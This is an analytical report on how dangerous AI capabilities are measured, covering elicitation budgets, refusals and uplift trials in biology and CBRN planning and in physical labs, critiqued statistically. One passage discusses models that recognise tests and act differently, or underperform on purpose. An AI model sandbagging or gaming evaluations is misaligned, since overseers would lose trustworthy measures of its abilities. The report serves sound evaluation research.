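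Extra computing helps less when a model can't tell that it has gone wrong. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger computing budgets helped with hacking challenges. But on a test of investigating attacks, the agent often used the extra computing to run more searches after it had missed the key clue.

### Refusals, further training and test awareness

A refusal usually scores the same as a wrong answer. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of a set of permitted biology questions, about 20 percentage points less than many other models. Suppose two models would each be right 80% of the time if they always answered, but one answers 76% of the questions and the other 96%. They score 61% and 77%, and the whole difference comes from refusals. Dropping the refused questions doesn't fix the comparison, because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which are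 the ones the test is about.

Providers' filters can block requests before they reach the model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), they blocked so many that only a fraction of the runs got as far as the evaluation. Refusals also depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it, so two testers who phrase the same task differently could get different scores from the same model.

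Further training can raise a model's success rate more than another attempt does. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that training a small open-weight model on hacking challenges raised its first-attempt success rate from 2.0% to 7.7%. A second attempt raised the untrained model's rate only to 3.0%. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival models was uneven in this way, because only gpt-oss had received special training.

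A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can push results in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. But such mentions are weak evidence that a score has changed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test and acting differently because of it can diverge substantially. Testers have no standard way to adjust scores for this, so they can do little more than report how often models show signs of recognising a test and make the tasks more realistic. If a model might underperform on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for a test method that overcomes this or a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

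### What the remedies cost

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budget sizes. This is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model. But in the experiments from *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, agents used a smaller share of larger budgets, so testers should report the amount used as well as the amount allowed.

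Equal budgets don't require identical prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends scoring every model the same way but lets testers tailor prompts and settings when they are looking for each model's best performance. Testers should do this tailoring on separate questions, and the guide suggests keeping only 20–30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. On a 200-question test, that leaves about 50. The standard error in the earlier example would double from 3.4 points to 6.8, so the tailoring would reduce bias but add noise. With a very large set of questions, testers can keep more for the final score.

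OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse hazardous requests. Such a version may take extra training, and it needs tight security. A company also can't make one from a rival's closed model. If only the rival's model still refuses, the company's new model seems to add more than it does. That is the safer mistake when deciding on safeguards, but it would make a public ranking unfair.

A safety margin allows for improvements made after the test. METR (2024) suggested one because the developer may keep improving a model before the next evaluation, and outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal its weights. Earlier work gave reasons to make the margin large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the improvements it surveyed raised benchmark scores as much as multiplying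 the training compute by more than five. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. More recently, METR relied on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of its measurements when it judged that further development beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk.

A margin causes false alarms. With a threshold of 70 and a margin of 10, a model that scores 60 needs stronger safeguards even if nobody ever gets it to 70. In a comparison of two models, equal margins cancel, as equal gaps do, so a margin changes the result only if the tester gives the new model a larger one. Giving the new model a larger margin makes sense when the baseline is fixed, since the tools of 2021 won't improve.

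Testers can also report the score at each level of effort. *Beyond Success Rate* describes how to do this without new runs, by counting how many finished runs had already succeeded within each smaller budget. The scores at smaller budgets are only approximate, because an agent told it had less to spend might have worked differently. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound.

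A curve also shows that a success-rate threshold is incomplete if it doesn't specify a token budget. In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, about 5.4 points, the model would pass a 20% threshold only with a budget of roughly 14 million tokens or more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore proposes writing both the budget (100 million tokens for its lowest cyber threshold) and the scaffold into the rule.

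### When equal effort is the wrong rule

Suppose the reference model has been public for a year and the testers have had the new one for a week. They spend a week on each, but for the reference model they can also use prompts, scaffolds and retrained versions that other people developed over the year. This is one way the gaps of 5 and 15 in the example above could arise.

For a decision about release, the testers should include what the public has learned about the reference model since its release and try to estimate the new model's future improvements, because attackers will use the reference model as it is now and the new model as it will be in a year. Ignoring those improvements would be fair if the testers wanted to know which model was better at launch. They can estimate the new model's improvement by running the reference model with the methods of its first week and again with today's.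 If it gained 10 points, they can add 10 to the new model's score, which gives 65 against the reference model's 55 and restores the missing lead. This correction is rough, and it may be too small if newer models gain more from the same techniques.

The right amount of effort also depends on who the threshold is about. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* relates elicitation techniques to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. A well-funded team could build a custom scaffold and pay for thousands of runs, but many novices couldn't, and some novices in trials have scored lower than the model did alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes putting in more effort than an attacker would as probably too conservative, but leaves open how much is appropriate.

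If a company wants to argue that its model adds little to what a rival's model already offers, it benefits from testing the rival's model thoroughly and its own lightly. It should have to show that it put at least as much effort into testing its own model.

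## Controlled trials of people on written tasks

An uplift study tests more directly whether a model helps people. In most such trials of dangerous capabilities, participants give written answers to questions, or they write a plan or laboratory protocol that nobody carries out. This keeps the trial safe and short, but it means researchers measure the quality of a document.

### How a written trial works

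Researchers recruit the kind of people a threshold refers to, such as novices or biologists with PhDs, and randomly assign them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the model. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Specialists then grade the work against a rubric (a list of points a good answer should cover) without knowing which group produced it.

It takes effort to keep graders from knowing which participants had help from a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon with 527 participants, one of the largest so far. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Before grading, facilitators removed participants' remarks that revealed a model had helped them. Four to six specialists then rated each plan. An experienced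 grader may still recognise a chatbot's prose.

Companies usually give participants a version of the model that rarely refuses. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to share it.

### Two early trials that found little

RAND, an American research institute, had this problem in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Fifteen teams planned a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and some with one of two language models as well. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

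The teams had public versions of models from the summer of 2023, and refusals hindered them. The trial also had only 15 teams. If they had been split evenly among the three conditions, the smallest increase in scores that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting would have been about two standard deviations, enough to put the average assisted team above about 98% of unassisted ones.

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, also from 2024, had 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as at most a mild uplift.

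That correction became the main point of dispute. OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a gain counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time. This stops researchers from testing many outcomes and reporting the lucky one, but it also hides real effects. If a trial with 25 experts per group had an 80% chance of detecting GPT-4's effect at the 5% level, it would have only about a 40% chance at the 0.25% level.

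In a hazard test, missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, which is a reason not to use such a strict correction. But dropping the correction after seeing the data would let analysts pick the answer they wanted. OpenAI could have avoided this dispute by naming one main outcome in advance, such as the experts' accuracy, and testing it at the full 5% significance level.

Anthropic got a similar result that year. It tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant gain, according to Gupta and colleagues.

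### Anthropic's planning trial

By 2025 the gains were much larger. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people. It is part of a comparison of seven AI companies that credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

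Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its cut-off for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times.

Opus 4 was therefore below the cut-off, but not clearly. Anthropic gives its score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 even if the control group's 25% is exact. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution. Every participant still made at least one mistake in their plans that Anthropic classed as a critical failure.

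How hard it is to reach a cut-off of 2.8 also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group scores 25%, the assisted group has to reach 70%. No model could reach the cut-off if the control group scores above 36%, because the assisted group would have to score more than 100%.

Anthropic contrasts its result with RAND's and points out that models had improved substantially since 2023. But Anthropic had also removed the refusals that hampered RAND's teams, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better models.

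Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6. It already gave its leading models the stronger safeguards, and it now reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. That makes sense for deciding on safeguards, but it leaves no measurement of how much more the newer models would help on this task.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's later trials mostly concern a higher threshold, and the participants have PhDs. In one of them, biologists write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. The rubric has 96 points and 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. These are the results from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model:

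| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Ratio to control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later 0.61 | 1.97 | 5.8, later 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | Not given | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.64 | 1.73 | 4.3 |

(The last ratio is the group's 0.64 divided by a control score of 0.37.)

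For Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. The group using the model averaged 1.97 times the control group's score, just under the first threshold. The trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed figure), the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. A trial of this size can show that the model helped, but not whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

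In February 2026, with Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced these criteria with a single one, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. It said the new criterion better reflects the obstacles people meet when turning a protocol into physical work. Two months later, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old criterion of 4.5 but was far from meeting the new one.

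There is a good argument for this change, although it looks bad to move a cut-off as models approach it. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, a participant who averages 4.5 of them would produce a flawless protocol only 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸). A participant who averages 1.8 would do so 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). The old criterion would have been triggered while almost every protocol was still unworkable. Anthropic had called it highly conservative when reporting on Opus 4.5.

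The change also made a partly relative test absolute. The new criterion counts only the assisted group's failures, so the verdict would be the same even if the control group did just as well. That is an awkward fit for a threshold about what a model adds.

### The dip at Opus 4.6

Participants who used Opus 4.6 scored lower than those who used its predecessor (0.52 versus 0.61) and made one more critical failure on average. If the difference in scores is due only to the models, Opus 4.6 was less helpful.

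Anthropic suggests that some of the difference may come from the time allowed, which was three days for Opus 4.6 and four for Opus 4.5. The later system card for Mythos Preview weakens that explanation. It reports that all participants had 16 hours to complete the task, so the Opus 4.5 groups apparently had an extra day but no extra working time. A shorter deadline should also have hurt the control group. The four-day control group scored about 0.34, judging by the ratio of 1.97, and the control group in the Mythos Preview comparison scored 0.37. If that group had three days, as the Opus 4.6 control group did, it did no worse with less time.

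Chance is a more plausible explanation. With 10 people per group and the same assumed standard deviation of 0.15, two equally helpful models would produce a gap of 0.09 or more about one time in five. The participants may also have differed, because Anthropic recruited separately for the two trials.

Changes in grading may also have contributed to the dip. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.668 for Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it reported 0.61 for what appears to be the same trial, without explaining the revision. The 0.06 difference is two-thirds the size of the dip. If Anthropic also regraded the control group, the ratio of 1.97 is out of date too.

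Opus 4.6 may still have been worse at this task. It scored slightly below Opus 4.5 on two automated virology tests, although it did better on several other biology tests. In a separate trial, 20 biologists with PhDs spent up to 20 hours on a report about new biological workflows. Those with the model scored roughly twice as high as the control group, and the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was not significant. A trial that small could easily fail to detect a moderate decline. The two models were probably about equally helpful, with the differences in scores due to noise, but these trials can't establish that.

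### Mythos Preview

Anthropic compared 12 people who used Mythos Preview with 10 who used Opus 4.6 and 6 who had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group scored significantly higher (0.64) than the internet-only group (0.37). The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 still had two critical failures each.

Mythos Preview had a lower uplift ratio than Opus 4.5 (1.73 against 1.97), although its users made fewer critical failures. The ratio depends heavily on the control group. The chart in Anthropic's system card includes a second control group, from the Opus 4.5 trial, and an online summary of the chart, *Section 2*, lists a control score of 0.27. Dividing by that instead of 0.37 would give a ratio of 2.4. The main control group also had only six people, so a single unusually good or bad protocol could change the ratio noticeably.

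The groups may not have come from one randomised trial. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, the same figure Anthropic published in February, so Anthropic probably reused the earlier results. Random assignment makes groups alike only if the researcher draws them from the same pool. A comparison with people recruited months earlier is closer to an observational study.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task without a human participant, using extra tools. Over five runs it averaged 4.0 critical failures, and its protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of protocols written by people who used the model. The biologists' expertise apparently added little to what the model could write alone.

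### Later Anthropic trials with teams

By June 2026, when it reported on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had moved from testing individuals to testing teams. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs were each paired with someone skilled at using language models, and each pair designed a strategy to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than all three with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

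With only six teams, that is weak evidence. If all six were equally good, two teams without specialists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise had no control arm and couldn't measure uplift. The teams took 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but nobody tested that estimate by trying the task without AI.

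In a separate trial of harmful planning, five three-person teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also reports "significant uplift" in chemistry over non-experts with only the internet, but gives no ratio, so this can't be compared with its earlier results.

### Novices who did worse than their models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using questions and computer-based problems instead of attack plans. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet also had scores on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

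Even the lower end of that interval is a large gain. The result is also more convincing than the ratios from Anthropic's planning trial, because there were more participants and each worked on several problems. But the ratio alone doesn't show how well the novices ended up performing, since a rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% both give about 4.16.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a trial of novices can underestimate the danger on any task that someone could hand over to a model. Such a trial gives a more realistic estimate when the person has to choose the questions, supply missing details and act on the answers.

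Refusals were also much less of an obstacle than they had been for RAND's teams. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially hazardous information.

### Writing a plan and improving one

In most trials, participants with a model use it from the start. A real attacker might already have a plan and ask a model to find its mistakes. Gupta and colleagues measured both kinds of help, which they call generative and revisionist uplift. Their participants had a little relevant education, typically at least one university-level course in the field but no completed degree. (For the nuclear task, they needed none.)

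Gupta and colleagues divided them into three groups:

- One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- A control group wrote a plan without the model and didn't return.
- A third group wrote a plan with the model on the first day and didn't return.

The researchers measured generative uplift by comparing the first-day plans written with the model to all those written without it. They measured revisionist uplift by comparing each revised plan to the same person's original. A field exceeded the threshold only if at least one measure of plan quality improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's range.

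Only the radiological plans met this standard, not the biological or nuclear ones. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not their science. After the trial, Amazon added safeguards to the model, and on a retest it no longer exceeded the threshold.

The distinction between the two kinds of help is useful because they moved in opposite directions in at least one field. But the design used by Gupta and colleagues probably overstates revisionist uplift. People who revised their plans had four more hours and a second look at their work, and either could have improved the plans without a model. The study needed some of the control group to come back and revise with the internet alone.

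Other parts of the rule make danger easier to miss. An attacker needs only one kind of help, so a model that greatly improves existing plans could be dangerous even if it is no use for starting one. The requirement of a 10-percentage-point increase is also poorly suited to rare outcomes. Technical specialists gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the increase on that measure could not have reached 10 points even if the chance without the model had been zero.

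### What the control arm may use

AI-written answers in search results have made an "internet only" control group harder to define than it was in 2023. If people in that group read those answers, the trial compares one model with another, and the measured uplift shrinks.

AI search can greatly reduce the measured benefit of a model if people in the control group use it. In Anthropic's planning trial, the average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with it. If one in five people in a control group got as much help from AI search as they would have got from Claude, the control average would be 33%, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.9. A company with a twofold cut-off would then conclude that its model was below it, even though the model had not changed.

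Researchers can forbid AI tools. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a traditional search engine, and one recent laboratory trial allowed websites, videos and read-only forums but no language models. Enforcing a ban requires supervision or software that blocks AI answers, particularly if people work from home. Even then, participants can still read AI-written web pages and use what they learned from chatbots before the trial.

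Whether to block AI answers for the control group depends on the baseline in the threshold. If the baseline is fixed at a time before modern chatbots, the researcher should block them, even though few people still work without them. If the baseline moves, the researcher should leave them available, because real attackers have them. Anthropic says its trial of Mythos Preview measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but it describes the control group only as having the internet, which by 2026 included a good deal of AI. If the six people in that group saw AI-written answers, the trial's figure of 1.73 understates the uplift over 2023 tools.

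Whichever rule they choose, researchers should record which pages and tools the control group opened. They could then report how often AI-written answers appeared and check whether the people who saw them did better.

### What graders can judge

Deloitte designed the rubric for Anthropic's virology trial and graded the planning trial. Hiring an outside firm is better than having a company's own staff grade its model, but the company still chooses and pays the grader. Having a second, independent panel grade a sample of the work would help readers see how much the scores depend on who gives them.

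Estimates of risk can depend a great deal on which experts make them. In the Amazon trial, technical specialists put the average chance of mass casualties from the model-assisted biological plans at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. Some disagreement is natural because the two panels know about different obstacles, but a sevenfold gap shows that nobody should read these figures as real probabilities. Comparing groups is safer, because a panel that is too generous to every plan may still rank the plans correctly.

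Rubrics tend to reward length. On an automated virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and Mythos Preview 0.81. Anthropic traced Mythos 5's lower score to shorter answers that often skipped small steps the rubric rewards, and didn't consider it a real loss of ability. The same bias can affect trials of people. A chatbot can fill in every heading of a plan in minutes, so the assisted group may get points for completeness that the control group didn't have time to earn.

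A larger problem is that nobody knows how well a high score predicts success in carrying out the plan. Researchers can't let anyone try, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that studies of uplift in biology have generally relied on hypothetical plans. Written trials could overstate the danger, because someone following a protocol might be unable to do a step that looks easy on paper, or understate it, because that person might notice an error and fix it. Anthropic itself warns that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying it out, and novices have so far gained less in laboratory trials than on written tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

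Researchers could check that a protocol's score predicts whether it works by having people write protocols for an ordinary, harmless laboratory task, grading the protocols, and then having other people follow them. If protocols with few critical failures usually worked and those with many didn't, the scores from hazardous tasks would deserve more trust.

### Comparing results for different models

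The published ratios, from 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7 to 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' trial, come from different tasks and participants, so they can't be read as a history of AI progress. The 4.16 compares accuracy among novices answering questions, while the 1.32 compares rubric scores among trained biologists writing a protocol. A novice who answers few questions correctly without help can improve by a much larger ratio than a biologist who already earns a third of the points.

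The deadline, participants, control group and grading can all change between trials, even within one company's series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that its safety benchmark scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier system cards, because graders, datasets and other details change.

A company that wants to know whether its new model helps people more than its last one should test both at the same time, with participants randomly assigned from one pool and graders who don't know which model anyone used. The graders should also re-mark some protocols from earlier trials, mixed in with the new ones. If the old protocols get lower marks than before, the grading has become stricter, and the company can correct for that before deciding that a model has got worse.

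## Controlled trials in physical laboratories

Researchers test whether a model helps with practical work as well as written plans by giving novices a laboratory, harmless materials and a goal, then measuring what they produce. These trials are slow and expensive, and very few exist.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using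 language models, then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers told them what to achieve and let them choose their own methods and materials. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

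Laboratory instruments measured most of the results, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The outcome therefore depended much less on specialists' opinions than it does in written trials. The researchers lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before they knew the results by group.

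The researchers also blocked AI tools for the control group, including the summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
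| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the control group completed the core tasks, compared with four people with access to models. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Many specialists had expected models to provide a clear benefit, and models had helped novices a lot on written tasks.

The best evidence of a benefit came from cell culture, where the model group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the people who dropped out may differ between the groups, so the comparison that includes everyone is more reliable.

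### Too few successes to detect a doubling

Only nine participants finished, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and the models would have appeared to help slightly. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

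Statistical power is the chance that a trial finds a significant effect when there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With p₀ = 0.066 and p₁ = 0.132, this gives 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per group. That figure is for a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and needs about 250. They had 76 and 77.

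The trial was underpowered because the tasks were much harder than pilot work had suggested. From the pilots, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the control group's actual completion rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

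So the trial is weak evidence against a doubling but good evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold gain as an example of an effect worth detecting, and a gain that large is far outside the interval, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

### One trial, two headlines

AI gave novices no significant help with the core tasks when each person's performance was counted as a single yes-or-no result. When the results of all five tasks were used, AI made novices an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. A journalist could accurately report either finding.

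The 1.4 comes from a Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing that completions were rare. The model assumes that people differ in general skill, tasks differ in difficulty, and the benefit of AI varies between tasks around a shared average. Tasks with many successes therefore influence the estimates for tasks with few. Cell culture, with 95 successes, provides far more information than the nine completions of the whole core sequence.

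Pooling the tasks raises the estimated ratio for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped. The widely quoted ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) is the prediction for a new, similar task, with an 86% probability that AI helps. Both intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean no benefit. Other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled results, but all of them depend on treating the tasks as related. If AI helps with cell culture but not with cloning, the pooled average is inaccurate for both.

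Hong and colleagues also divided each task except the warm-up into steps and recorded how far each person got. They used an ordinal analysis, which gives credit for partial progress, whereas a yes-or-no measure treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. This is much weaker evidence than winning 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts with a lead will tend to keep it.

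If the trial had lasted longer, the model group's greater progress might have led to more completions. But in cloning, that group was ahead until the final step and then fell behind. The models probably helped people get started, but it is unclear whether they helped anyone finish.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with only ten participants. They were employees with no laboratory experience who attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

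On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without, and a chemical test confirmed the intended product for three and two of them, respectively. The first-attempt ratio of 3 is larger than any ratio in the table above, but chance alone would produce a lead at least that large for the model group 26% of the time. With one success in the control group, the difference would have been significant only if all five people with the model had succeeded, even on a one-sided test. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect.

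A pilot this small is mainly useful for finding out what goes wrong. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed participants down.

The Los Alamos team concluded that its task was too easy because most of the control group eventually completed it, and recommended tasks that almost nobody can do without AI. Such tasks work if the model makes a huge difference, but they require a much larger trial to detect a moderate one. When only 1% of people succeed without the model, detecting a doubling of the success rate requires about 2,300 people per group.

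The team's other, more practical suggestion is to split a procedure into segments and let participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Hong and colleagues partly did this by supplying the materials for virus production, so that people who had failed at cloning could still try it.

### Bad advice from older models

When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Participants had access to GPT-5, but only for roughly the last third of the sessions. Even if the trial was meant to measure mid-2025 models, and later trials can use its results as a baseline, that doesn't help someone who has to make a decision about a model today.

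In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see why the models hadn't helped more. In cloning, participants had to choose the right starting materials and method before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but the review found that many of them had requested several possibilities and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt.

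Twelve people succeeded at cloning, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The first figure makes laboratory work look like the main obstacle. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials the same 41% chance, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose badly may also have been worse in the laboratory, but it shows how much a few wrong answers from the models could have affected the result.

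Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. I would expect these models to have a larger effect, but nobody can tell how large from transcripts, because participants still have to follow the advice correctly.

### How people used the models

Another objection is that the participants didn't know how to use the models well. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment can be easier to diagnose than a description. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

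Hong and colleagues checked whether participants who used a model more did better at cell culture and found no clear relationship. But the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with a substantial benefit. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking. And the amount of use doesn't measure how well someone uses the model.

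Whether participants' poor use of the models is a flaw in the trial depends on whom the result is meant to describe. The four-hour course probably gave them more preparation than an ordinary novice would have when starting out. But a determined attacker could spend months learning to use the models, so the trial may underestimate how much the models would help that person.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

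Laboratory trials are partly a response to the idea that biology depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship rather than from reading. If so, a model could answer every textbook question correctly and still not help a novice much.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this is not a reason for reassurance. They cite a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and argue that what such projects need to succeed can be described in words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a virus.

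Brent and McKelvey's examples show that some people succeed despite little hands-on experience. But one person's success is weak evidence of how many others would fail, and a novice may fail to follow even accurate instructions. About 95% of participants in the 2025 trial didn't complete the core tasks, even though they had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned.

That failure rate doesn't prove that a lack of hands-on skill was the obstacle either, since many people in the model group made mistakes in the cloning task before they started the laboratory work. More than half of the novices also succeeded without AI at cell culture, which depends on careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

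"Tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, by their estimate. The cell culture results fit this account. Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The low completion rate is a reason for caution about this claim, because people who can do each step may still struggle to do all of them.

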